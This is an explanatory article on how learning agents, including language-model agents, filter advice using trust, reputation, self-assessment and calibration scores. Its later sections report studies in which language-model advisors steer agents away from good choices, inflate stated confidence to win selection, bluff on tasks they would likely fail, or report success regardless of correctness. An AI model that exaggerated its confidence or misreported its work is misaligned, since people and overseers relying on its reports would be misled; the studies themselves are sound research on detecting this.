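# Trust and reputation for filtering advice among learning agents

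## How advice can harm a learning agent

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions, observes what follows and adjusts its later choices. When several such agents face similar problems, one (the advisee) can avoid some trial and error by asking another (the advisor) what to do. The advisee then decides whether to use the answer. Bad advice can do more damage than a single wasted step, because the advisee learns from it and may repeat the error long after the exchange. Trust and reputation mechanisms filter advice by using past evidence to estimate how far an advisee should rely on a given advisor.

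### Learning from rewards

Most research on advice between agents uses reinforcement learning, a set of methods for learning from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the usual set-up. At each step, the environment is in some state *s* and the agent picks an action *a*. The agent then receives a reward *r*, a number that measures how good the step was, and the environment moves to a new state *s′*. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward over the whole run, which may mean accepting a poor reward now for better ones later. For a program that controls traffic lights, the state might be the length of the queues, the action a division of green time between the roads, and the reward a number that rises as waiting times fall.

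To compare actions, an agent can estimate a value Q(*s*,*a*): the total reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. The method called Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and corrects an entry after each step:

Q(*s*,*a*) ← Q(*s*,*a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*,*a′*) − Q(*s*,*a*) ]

The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and the discount factor γ sets how much future reward counts. Suppose an entry is 2, the step brings a reward of 1, the best entry in the new state is 5, γ is 0.8 and α is 0.5. The step's estimated value is then 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5, so the entry moves halfway from 2 to 5, which is 3.5.

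Each entry depends on the entries of the states that follow, so an error in one spreads to the entries of the states that lead to it. The table also has entries for states the agent has never visited. These still hold the programmer's initial values, yet the agent can read off a "best" action from them.

*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), points out that after each action an agent learns the reward and the next state, but not which action would have been best in the long run. Trial and error is slow because the agent has to find that out by trying alternatives, many of them bad. Advice supplies the missing information, or at least another agent's guess at it.

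### Advice, trust and reputation

Learning agents can share other information besides advice. *On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (Nunes and Oliveira, 2002) describes the alternatives, drawing on Tan (1993). Agents can share observations, which in effect gives each one extra sensors elsewhere in the environment, but this may take a lot of communication, and the recipient has to know how to interpret a view from another position. They can share past episodes, which are records of states, actions and rewards, but if all of them share everything, they come to behave like a single learner and may all follow the same path through the possible solutions. They can also share internal parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, if their internal structures are similar enough for one agent's parameters to be meaningful in another.

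To get advice, an agent only has to describe a state, and the advisor returns the action it would take there. Neither agent needs to know how the other learns, so advice suits groups whose members learn in different ways. Nunes and Oliveira regard this exchange as a selective way of sharing episodes. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) call action the only prominent unit of knowledge that software, machines and living beings can all exchange. Their example is a video game's hint system, which can suggest a move to a human player even though it cannot transfer its parameters. Most of the teacher-student algorithms surveyed in *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also give advice in the form of actions.

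The drawback of this simplicity is that the advisee receives an action without the evidence for it. An advisee told "60% green for the north-south road" cannot see whether the answer is based on a thousand similar cases or none, so it needs some other reason to believe it.

Researchers call that ground trust, though their definitions vary. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) quotes the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who defines trust as one party's subjective probability that another will perform an action on which the first party's welfare depends. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines it as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or reciprocate, when it could gain by defecting. This second definition fits markets, where a seller may cheat, but a broader one works better for advice. Trust in an advisor is the advisee's own estimate,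 from evidence, of how good the advisor's advice will be, so it can be low even for an honest advisor who is usually wrong.

Reputation is an estimate of an advisor's quality based on reports from several agents. It can differ from an individual agent's trust in that advisor. Jøsang points out that it makes sense to trust someone despite a bad reputation, because one's own experience may outweigh the general opinion.

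A situation is the state, type of task or context in which the advisee seeks advice. It can be as narrow as one row of a Q-learning table or as broad as "rush hour". In Jøsang's terms, every trust relationship has a scope. Alice may trust Bob to look after her child, and Bob may trust Eric to fix his car, but this gives Alice no reason to leave her child with Eric.

### The traffic-light experiment

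Nunes and Oliveira wanted to know whether agents that learn by different methods could help one another while all of them were still learning and none was an expert. They wrote a traffic simulator in which each agent controlled the lights at one crossing with four incoming lanes. No roads connected the crossings, so each agent's decisions affected only its own traffic. At the start of each green-yellow-red cycle, the agent chose how to split the green time between the north-south and east-west lanes. Cars entered at rates that varied over time. Each agent's score, called its "quality", was higher when the cars at its crossing had spent less time on the road.

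Three of the four learners used a small neural network to set the share of green time from the state of the crossing, and differed in how they adjusted its weights. The random-walk agent changed the weights at random and kept a change if the average quality over the next epoch, a block of 50 light cycles, beat its best so far. The simulated-annealing agent also made random changes but sometimes accepted a worse result, though less often as training went on. This can help a learner escape a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The evolutionary agent kept a population of 20 to 30 networks and bred each new generation from the best of them by mutation and recombination. The fourth learner used Q-learning, with a table of 286 or 1,225 states depending on how much the agents could observe. A fifth crossing served as a baseline, with a fixed rule that set the lights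 in proportion to the traffic and took no part in the exchange of advice.

At the start of each epoch, every agent broadcast its best score, the highest average quality it had reached in any one epoch. Before each light cycle, an agent compared its average for the current epoch with the best score any of its peers had advertised. If its average was below a fraction *d* (usually 0.8) of that score, it sent that peer a description of its current state and asked for advice. With a best advertised score of 0.75, for example, an agent would ask whenever its own average fell below 0.6. The advisor ran the state through the parameters from its own best epoch and sent back the resulting share of green time. Nunes and Oliveira allowed no requests in the first 2 to 10 epochs, to keep out random advice.

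The advisee learned from the answer instead of simply carrying it out, which matters most for the question of harm. An agent with a neural network treated the answer as the correct response and used backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, to move its output towards that response. The Q-learning agent looked up the action closest to the advice and rewarded it in its table, using its own record of past transitions to estimate the state that would have followed. The advisee worked out its own response and set the lights only after this update. Advice thus changed the advisee's policy directly, and no step checked whether a particular answer had helped.

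Nunes and Oliveira ran 30 trials, most of them 1,600 epochs long, to compare learning with and without advice. They expected advice to disturb learning at the start, because Tan had seen this happen among cooperating Q-learning agents. It happened occasionally, but in other trials the agents with advice reached a reasonable quality much faster than those without. In *On Learning by Exchanging Advice* (2003), a version of the study published a year later, they report that the fast start was more common than the disturbance and suggest that it may be an advantage specific to mixed groups.

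In one trial the simulated-annealing agent found a much better way of running its lights, and within a few epochs its advice had helped the random-walk and Q-learning agents improve suddenly by more than 10%. The evolutionary agent also improved, but less steeply. The designers had hoped for this effect most, but it was less common than they expected, as was a better final result for the best agent. Usually, advised agents quickly came close to the best agent's quality and then made minor improvements. Occasionally they stalled after this fast start, and agents learning alone gradually overtook them. However, advice seemed to protect against bad luck. Some agents without it got stuck in a poor solution for the rest of the trial, which rarely happened to agents that could ask for advice.

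These results are preliminary, as the two researchers say. Traffic, lane size, car speed and the algorithms' settings all varied across the 30 trials. Harm is also hard to measure because the published curves mainly track the best quality reached so far. Such a curve can never go down, so it can show that an agent stopped improving but not that it got worse.

### How a high score came to recommend bad advice

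Nunes and Oliveira noticed that some agents never met very heavy traffic because they had a lucky start and a lucky sequence of early trials. Their high scores were accurate for the traffic they had seen, but the parameters behind those scores had never been tested in a jam. When a peer in heavy traffic looked for help, it relied on the advertised score and asked one of these agents. The advisor ran the unfamiliar state through its best parameters, which produce an answer for any input, and the advisee trained on that answer as if it were correct. The problem was easy to see with the Q-learning agent, which was still giving advice late in a trial about states it had never visited.

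The advice was harmful because it came, in the researchers' words, "stamped with the 'quality' of an expert". The score measured an agent's average performance in its own traffic, but the advisee used it to predict how good the agent's advice would be in a different kind of traffic.

The rule for requesting advice probably made this worse. An agent's average drops when its cars wait for a long time, so agents in heavy traffic are likely to make a disproportionate share of the requests. Controlling a crossing well from the start can both raise an agent's score and leave it with fewer jams to learn from. Advisors using the simpler of the experiment's two state descriptions also couldn't tell a jam from light traffic with the same proportions, because that description gave only each lane's share of the incoming cars.

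Overall scores can also mislead when teachers use different reward scales. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, Mesto and Cruz (2025) let a Q-learning student choose among five teachers by the reward each had accumulated. All five had trained to reach the same goal, but their rewards for reaching it differed. The student chose one teacher 93% of the time, although that teacher's scale gave only 5 points for reaching the goal and another's gave 100. Mesto and Cruz attribute this to small penalties: early on, when most attempts fail, a teacher with a low penalty per step loses the fewest points. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a teacher with an even smaller penalty was among three that together received about 5% of the choices. Either way, the ranking depended on the reward scales, and a student that follows such a ranking may learn little about whose advice is best.

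### Three causes of bad advice

The advisor in the heavy-traffic case was a good controller and had nothing to gain by misleading anyone, but its advice was bad because it concerned situations outside the advisor's experience. Advice can also be bad because the advisor is incompetent or dishonest, and a filter that catches one of these faults may miss the others.

The simplest way advice can harm a learning agent is through an incompetent advisor. Mesto and Cruz tested this with a student that had to find a goal on a grid, where the goal moved every ten episodes. The student reached the goal 18.1% of the time without a teacher and 85% of the time with a teacher that was always available and always right. When the teacher was available 60% of the time and right in 60% of its answers, the student's success rate was 52.3%. When both figures were 20%, the student did no better than on its own.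 Mesto and Cruz attribute the decline to wrong answers, which push the Q values in the wrong direction and, below a certain accuracy, outweigh the right ones. The threshold of about 60% should not be carried over to other systems, because a wrong answer in this experiment was always the action the teacher itself rated worst, and an ordinary bad advisor makes milder mistakes. The experiment also could not show bad advice making the student much worse than having no teacher, because the student without a teacher already rarely reached the goal.

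Much smaller error rates can also matter. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, found that a simulated four-legged robot was still sensitive to the errors of an advisor that was right 90% of the time. Their system stored advice for later use but could not judge its quality. Because bad advice can do harm, *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a teacher must have an optimal policy, one that no other agent can outperform. No advisor can guarantee this when all the agents are still learning.

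Harmful advice is harder to detect when the advisor's expertise lies in a different situation, because the advisor's record is good. Even a good advisor's advice can do harm if the agent applies it too broadly. Liang and Cruz had their robot reuse stored advice whenever its current state resembled the one for which the advice was meant. With a loose standard of resemblance, the robot learned faster at first, but later it kept applying advice that no longer fitted and never settled on a good policy. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the seemingly harmless rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up" made learning markedly worse in a simple environment without any threats. Going up is presumably right on many ladders, but the rule left out the exceptions.

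Whether advice helps also depends on what the advisee does next. An advisor's Q value for an action assumes that whoever takes it will then follow the advisor's policy, but Fachantidis and colleagues point out that an advisee usually goes back to its own. A bold move that works only with an expert follow-up is therefore poor advice for a novice. In their Pac-Man tests, teachers advised on every fourth move. The best player among the teachers averaged 3,634 points alone but was not the best teacher. The weakest player averaged 2,493, with some of the steadiest scores, yet it improved every student it advised and was close to the best teacher. Some other pairings left students worse off than no advice.

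Dishonesty differs from both, because a dishonest advisor may know exactly what the advisee should do. *Under the Influence* (2026) tests this situation with agents built on large language models. An agent browses websites, merges code or shops online, and an advisor, also a language model, suggests each move. The researchers gave the advisor the best solution to each task and instructed it either to help or to steer the agent away from the best choice, in some cases towards the worst. When the advisor is trying to mislead, greater competence makes it more dangerous. Nunes and Oliveira did not have to deal with dishonesty, because none of their agents could gain from another's traffic jam. Ramchurn and colleagues describe the opposite setting, open systems in which agents serve different owners and an agent that has cheated can return under a new identity.

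### The proposal

Nunes and Oliveira concluded that bad advice and blind reliance can hinder learning, "sometimes beyond recovery". They did not say in how many trials this happened. They proposed a three-part remedy but did not test any part of it in that study.

Advisors should measure the quality of their own advice. This would address the heavy-traffic failure, because the Q-learning agent already counted the transitions it had seen and could have detected that it had none for that state. This measure does not protect against a dishonest advisor, which can misstate both its advice and its confidence.

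Advisees should develop trust relationships with their advisors, an idea the two researchers later turned into explicit rules. Trust learned from results does not depend on whether the advisor is honest or knows how good its advice is, but the advisee has to take some bad advice before it learns to refuse it.

Finally, an advisee should keep a separate trust value for each agent in each situation, so that it can tell which agent is the expert on its current problem. A single trust value for the lucky traffic controller would have been high, but accurate only in light traffic.

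## How an advisor can estimate the quality of its own advice

An overall score, like the one the traffic-light agents advertised, combines an agent's performance in states it handles well and states it handles badly. But an advisee needs advice for one particular state, often an unusual one. It is more useful for the advisor to report a self-assessment, its own estimate of how good its advice is for that state.

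The same problem arises with agents built on language models. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, compared 14 such agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in phone apps. Phone tasks, payments and the music app each had a different best agent. Asking a model how skilled it is overall does not solve this problem. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that when models were given a description of a whole task, their ratings of their own skill were comparatively unreliable. Their answers to individual cases were more informative, because in many tasks the models were more accurate where they gave more extreme probabilities.

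### Signals for a single state

An agent that learns from rewards already holds several numbers about each state. One is the reward it expects there, which in a Q-learning table is the highest entry in that state's row. This number measures how well the advisor would expect to do if it were in charge, rather than how good its advice is. Even a perfect controller expects less reward in a traffic jam than a careless one expects on an empty road. Comparing the advisor's expected reward with the advisee's for the same state removes much of the effect of the state's difficulty, as long as both agents use the same reward scale and their surroundings respond to actions in the same way. Unvisited states remain a problem because programmers sometimes set the table's initial values high to make the agent try everything, which gives the least familiar states the highest expected rewards.

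A count of past visits to the state measures how much evidence the advisor has, but not what it learned from those visits. An advisor stuck in a poor routine adds to the count with every repetition. Counts also go out of date when other agents change their behaviour, so a hundred old visits may be worth less than ten recent ones. Where states rarely recur exactly, the advisor has to count visits to similar states, and the result depends on how it measures similarity. For example, an advisor that observes only each lane's share of the traffic can't distinguish quiet roads from jams, so it would count its experience of quiet roads as experience of jams.

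The advisor can also look at the spread of its action values, though this is an unreliable sign of how much it knows. Some researchers have read a low spread as a sign of uncertainty, but it can also mean that the choice does not matter. For example, an advisor may value 30%, 50% and 70% green time at 4.0, 4.1 and 4.0 because it has learned from a thousand visits that every split works equally well on an empty road. A wide spread, meanwhile, can come from very little experience. If every entry starts at 0 and one action happens to bring a reward of 10, a single update with a learning rate of 0.5 can open a gap of 5.

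An advisor can also measure disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same problem from different random starting points or on different samples of experience. The models should give similar answers where they have had plenty of experience, and are likely to differ where they have had little. This helps advisors that use neural networks, which have no table of visits. It can also distinguish a lack of experience from a choice that doesn't matter, because models that have all learned that the choice doesn't matter will agree on that.

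Agreement among models is misleading when they share an error. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three companies' language models to predict, before any work began, whether attempts at coding tasks would succeed. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of the shared predictions were correct. When the researchers showed the models finished code and told them to look for bugs before predicting, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct. Models in an ensemble trained by a single advisor would probably share even more errors.

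### The advisor in the 2005 system

In *Learning by Exchanging Advice*, Oliveira and Nunes (2005) extended their earlier work with a system whose advisors reported on the state in question. They tested it on a game in which pairs of predators chase prey across a grid, and on a new traffic simulation that used car counts from Lisbon. Their earlier experiments had shown that the best performer was not always the best advisor, most often because the same action had different effects in the advisor's and the advisee's environments.

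In the new system, an advisor announced the reward it expected in the advisee's state. It based this estimate on records that every agent kept for its current, last and best epochs. Each agent also recorded the epoch in which it had saved the parameters it used for giving advice. An advisor could therefore report how similar its own past case had been and what reward the same choice had brought. Oliveira and Nunes required all agents to keep these records because some learning algorithms store nothing about the states they have encountered.

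In the traffic simulation, agents past the novice stage used the announced reward to decide whether to ask. An agent asked for advice if

tolerance × (reward the advisor announces) > (reward the agent expects itself)

The tolerance was 1 for ordinary agents and 0.9 for the best ones. If an advisor announced a reward of 0.40, one of the best agents would ask for advice only if it expected less than 0.36 on its own. Afterwards, the advisee could compare the promised reward with the one it received.

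Each agent also tracked several measures of its overall performance, including a decaying best score. After each epoch, the agent set this to the higher of its new score and the old best multiplied by a factor between 0.9 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a score of 0.75 would count as 0.44 five epochs later, so an agent could not rely on one lucky epoch for the rest of the trial.

Another of these measures, self-confidence, was a single number for each agent. An agent multiplied it by a preset factor slightly above 1 when it did well compared with its peers, and by one slightly below 1 when it did badly. The comparison helps an agent work out whether its policy has got worse or its problem has got harder. For example, if rush hour lowers every agent's score, none falls behind the others. The method fails when conditions worsen for only one agent. Oliveira and Nunes give the example of a crossing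 that receives all the traffic because of its neighbours' mistakes. Its controller would look incompetent whatever it did. A single number also could not show which states an advisor handled well. The system used self-confidence to stop agents from changing learning stage, for example from novice to a more independent stage, because of one exceptional result.

In the traffic tests, advice mainly helped the evolutionary agents, which were the weaker learners. With one crossing per location, their average score rose from 0.311 without advice to 0.368 with it, while the Q-learning agents' score rose from 0.381 to 0.387. With two connected crossings, the evolutionary agents' score rose from 0.228 to 0.246, but the Q-learning agents' score fell from 0.306 to 0.301. These tests compared the whole system with no advice, so they don't isolate the effect of the advisors' self-assessments.

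### Confidence from counting visits

In 2017, da Silva, Glatt and Costa, in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simpler method for groups in which every agent is still learning. Before acting, an agent may broadcast its state and ask for advice. The more often it has visited the state, the less likely it is to ask. Each agent that receives the request is more likely to answer the more often it has visited that state itself:

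P(ask) = (1 + υ)^(−√*n*)

P(answer) = 1 − (1 + υ)^(−log₂ *n*)

Here *n* is the number of times the agent itself has visited the state, and υ is a scaling constant set to 0.5. An agent in a new state always asks for advice, and after 16 visits it asks about 20% of the time. An agent that has visited the state only once never answers requests. After 4 visits it answers 56% of them, and after 16 visits it answers 80%.

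A second version, for agents that keep action values, replaces log₂ *n* with √*n* multiplied by the gap between the state's best and worst action values. Torrey and Taylor had earlier used this gap alone to measure how much a state matters, so that a fully trained teacher would volunteer advice only where a wrong move would lose a lot of reward. Da Silva and colleagues expected the gap to be misleading when the teacher is still learning, because its values depend heavily on the order in which it has tried actions. Multiplying by √*n* reduces this problem because a gap seen after one visit counts a tenth as much as the same gap after a hundred.

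The test was a simulated robot soccer game in which three learning attackers faced a goalkeeper that used a champion team's program. Results were averaged over 50 runs of 5,000 training episodes each. With the gap alone, the attackers did worse than without advice between about episodes 100 and 750, and no better afterwards. With visit counts alone, they did better than without advice for part of the run and again from episode 4,000. With the two combined, they did better from about episode 1,400 to the end and used less than 40% of the advice they were allowed. *An Advising Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2017), a shorter account, reports that a slightly simpler visit-based formula improved final performance by roughly 6%.

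The method assumes that an agent's policy improves with practice. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the number of visits is a "very coarse" estimate of quality because it doesn't reflect, for instance, how efficiently each agent learns. When one of the three attackers was already trained, the team performed worse between episodes 100 and 400 using visit counts alone than it did without advice.

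### Calibration and the Brier score

If advisors report the probability that their advice is right, an advisee can compare them more easily than if one reports 40 visits and another reports an expected reward of 0.3. The designer first has to define "right", for example as bringing the advisee a higher reward than its own choice would have.

An advisor is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that advice given with 70% confidence is right 70% of the time. A common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers group pieces of advice into bands by stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the actual success rate in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each band by the number of pieces of advice in it.

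A useful report needs discrimination as well as calibration, meaning that the advisor must give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always reports its overall accuracy has a calibration error of zero but gives its right and wrong answers the same score. An advisor that did this would again be advertising only an overall score. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

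The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. For each piece of advice, the penalty is

(*p* − *y*)²

where *p* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the advice was right and 0 if it was wrong. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Suppose an advisor is right 90% of the time in light traffic and 10% of the time in jams, and half of its requests come from each. If it always reports its overall accuracy of 0.5, its score is 0.25. If it reports 0.9 for light traffic and 0.1 for jams, its expected score is 0.09. Both ways of reporting are perfectly calibrated, but the second shows the advisee when to listen.

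Now suppose an advisor is right 30% of the time in some state. If it reports 0.3, its expected penalty is

0.3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.147 + 0.063 = 0.21

If it reports 0.9, the expected penalty is

0.3 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.7 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.003 + 0.567 = 0.57

In general, an advisor that is right with probability *q* and reports *p* has an expected penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and does not depend on the report. The second comes from misreporting and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. In the example, the two terms are 0.21 and 0.36.

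The Brier score is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) defines such a rule as one that gives every untruthful report a worse expected score than the truthful one. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, the same advisor would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly reporting 0.3 but only 0.30 for reporting 0, so it would do best to claim that its advice was certainly wrong.

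### Whether language models can tell when they are right

A language model can state its probability of success when asked, even though it has no table of visits to consult. Most studies from 2025 and 2026 find that these probabilities are far too high but still carry some information. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) tested three families of models and found that all the models overestimated their success before attempting a task. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they could not.

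Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents were similarly overconfident but worse at telling successes from failures. They gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models and then asked each model to review finished solutions. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a success rate of 73% when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against a true 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%. The AUROC of these reviews was between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than guessing. Predictions made before the work began were slightly better at identifying successes, but the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers suggest that when a solution looks plausible, the reviewer becomes more confident and pays less attention to how difficult the task is.

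A newer, more capable model showed the same overconfidence on much harder problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. After the researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate of success was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 of them (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 from answering 10.3% every time. Its estimates still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70.

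The study's design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because problems chosen for their high estimates will include many on which the estimate was too high. Even so, the result separates two faults. If an advisor exaggerates consistently, an advisee with a record of its past reports can scale new ones down. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled one model's predictions in this way and cut its calibration error to 0.01. Rescaling cannot help if the advisor gives right and wrong answers the same probability.

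On some tasks, a model's confidence also fails to rank its correct answers above its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to judge writers' ages from their writing. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher when the model was wrong. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent working in business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. The study links this to feedback, because faulty code produced error messages but a breach of company policy usually produced none. If feedback is the reason, an advisor's self-assessment is least reliable where mistakes have no visible consequences.

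*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that models' reports of effort and ability predicted correctness better than their stated confidence did, especially on harder tasks. Training can also improve a model's predictions of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used a reward derived from the Brier score to train a small language model to state, at each step of a task, how likely it was to succeed in the end. On recorded attempts in three simulated environments, its AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

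Part of that gain came from simple cues. In two of the environments, a predictor that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the model's output did better than the trained model. When Hathidara removed the effect of these cues, the trained model still had some real ability to discriminate. Further tests with an agent acting in a live environment showed that it had learned which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The first ability is more valuable for giving advice, because an advisor has to recognise the kinds of situation it handles badly.

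### When the advisor gains from being consulted

Honesty is an advisor's best strategy under the Brier score only if the advisor cares about nothing but its score. Boutilier gives the example of a weather forecaster who advises a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony in the park. If the forecaster's relative owns the indoor venue, the forecaster may falsely predict rain and accept a poor score. Advisors have a similar incentive to mislead if they gain money, influence or further work when an advisee chooses them.

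Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when lying pays. Suppose an advisor can get itself chosen by raising its report by *d* above its true belief. Lying pays if

benefit of being chosen > η*d*²

where η is the weight of the Brier score in the advisor's total payoff. The advisor that is right 30% of the time pays 0.36 in extra penalty for reporting 0.9, if η is 1. It will therefore lie if selection is worth more than 0.36. If its strongest rival reports 0.34, however, a report of 0.35 is enough, and this costs only 0.0025. A larger η raises the price of lying but cannot remove the incentive, because some advisors will always be just short of the cutoff.

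Zhou and colleagues tested this on language-model agents that competed for selection in web searches. When selection brought a reward, the agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed it.

Boutilier's remedy adjusts the advisor's payment to cancel whatever the advisor gains from the decision, so that only the score influences the report. In a test where agents could look up the payoff of each possible report, this reduced the share that crossed the cutoff from 75.3% to 2.1%. The designer must know how much selection is worth to each advisor, however. When Zhou and colleagues added a 5% error to that value, the system made the same selection as under honest reporting only about 15% of the time. Their own more elaborate payment rule raised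 this to 46.5%.

Without such payments, fear of losing the advisee's trust may be the only thing keeping an advisor honest. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, modelled an agent that earns a fee each time a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds. They proved that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium, meaning that an agent free to choose its reports would gain by departing from it. If the user believed that every report was honest, they would put a failure after a confident report down to bad luck, so the agent could bluff without losing their trust.

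Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report came from the incentive, not ignorance. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. On real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances, the game doubled the gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The game also halved the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers. Scepticism can recover only part of the user's loss. Arghal and colleagues calculated that 71% of the loss came from information the reports no longer contained, which even a user who knew exactly how the agent exaggerated could not recover.

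These incentives do not arise in every group. The robot soccer players all received the same reward, so a false claim of expertise would have lowered the advisor's reward as much as the advisee's.

### Choosing advisors by their own claims

When some advisors exaggerate, choosing the one with the highest claim can be worse than choosing at random. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest claims. Three ways of choosing agents were each tested on 100 tasks. Random choice gave an average quality of 0.68. Choosing by claimed quality gave 0.55, because every task went to an agent that had exaggerated. Choosing by true quality gave 0.95.

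The size of this effect depends on the set-up. Prakash varied the number of dishonest agents, the amount they exaggerated and the size of the group. Self-claimed quality did worse than random choice in 10 of the 36 combinations. In most of these 10, at least 30% of the agents were dishonest and their exaggeration was medium or large. With few dishonest agents or mild exaggeration, the claims could still be useful.

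Prakash also tested the rules on three versions of Anthropic's Claude models with ten reasoning tasks. Prakash gave the highest claim to the weakest version, which could answer in only one or two sentences. Choosing by claims gave an average mark of 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 for random choice. This is weak support because the difference is small, there were only ten tasks, and the judge was one of the competing models. Prakash set the inflated claims in both experiments, so neither shows how often real agents would make them.

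Each claim in these experiments was also a single figure for the agent's overall quality. The results therefore show that ranking advisors by unchecked claims is dangerous, but not that an advisor's estimates of its own quality in particular situations are useless. Prakash proposes that systems label each quality score by its origin, so that an agent choosing an advisor can give less weight to the advisor's own claim than to a score measured from its past work.

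## How an advisee can score advice and keep a record of each advisor

An advisee that cannot rely on its advisors' claims can still judge the advisors by the results of following their advice. It needs a way to score each piece of advice and a record that combines an advisor's past scores into a measure of trust. The choice of score comes first because averaging over a record reduces only random errors. If the scores are biased, collecting more of them makes the advisee more confident in a wrong estimate.

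### Scoring a single piece of advice

The simplest score is the reward that follows the advice. An advisor cannot easily fake this reward, but it also depends on luck and on how difficult the state is. Luck evens out over many trials, but an advisor consulted mostly in difficult states, such as traffic jams, will keep scoring lower than one consulted on quiet roads.

Rewards can also come late. In *Peer Learning*, Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023) tested agents in a grid world where the only reward came from reaching a goal. When a malicious advisor sent an agent away from the goal, the agent got the same immediate reward as it would have for following perfect advice. An advisee could instead score a whole epoch, which gives the consequences time to appear, but then every advisor it used in that epoch shares the credit or blame. In his doctoral thesis, *Learning From Multiple Sources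 in Heterogeneous Groups of Agents*, Nunes (2005) points out that responsibility is easier to assign if the advisee keeps one advisor for the whole period. But the advisee then learns about only one advisor at a time.

A compromise is to add the advisee's own estimate of the position in which the advice has left it:

score = *r* + γ Q(*s′*,*a′*)

Here *a′* is the action the advisee would take in the new state *s′*. In the grid world, a step away from the goal now gets a lower score because the new state is worth less. But the score is unreliable early in training, when the advisee's Q values are still poor.

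Another score compares the reward an advisor predicted with the reward that followed. This partly corrects for difficult states, since a well-informed advisor predicts less reward in them. But the score measures how accurate the predictions are, not how good the advice is. An advisor that predicts 0.2 and whose advice earns 0.2 has a perfect record, yet it is less useful than one that predicts 0.8 and whose advice earns 0.7. The advisee therefore also has to consider the size of the prediction, which gives advisors a reason to inflate it.

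The advisee can also score advice before acting on it, by looking up its own value estimate for the suggested action. This lets it detect bad advice without following it, but a beginner's estimates are unreliable. Derstroff and colleagues warn that an agent may reject an expert's advice because its own value estimates are undertrained. If it never tries the suggested action, it doesn't get the experience that would correct the estimate. By the time its estimates are accurate enough to recognise an expert, the agent has less to gain from the expert's advice.

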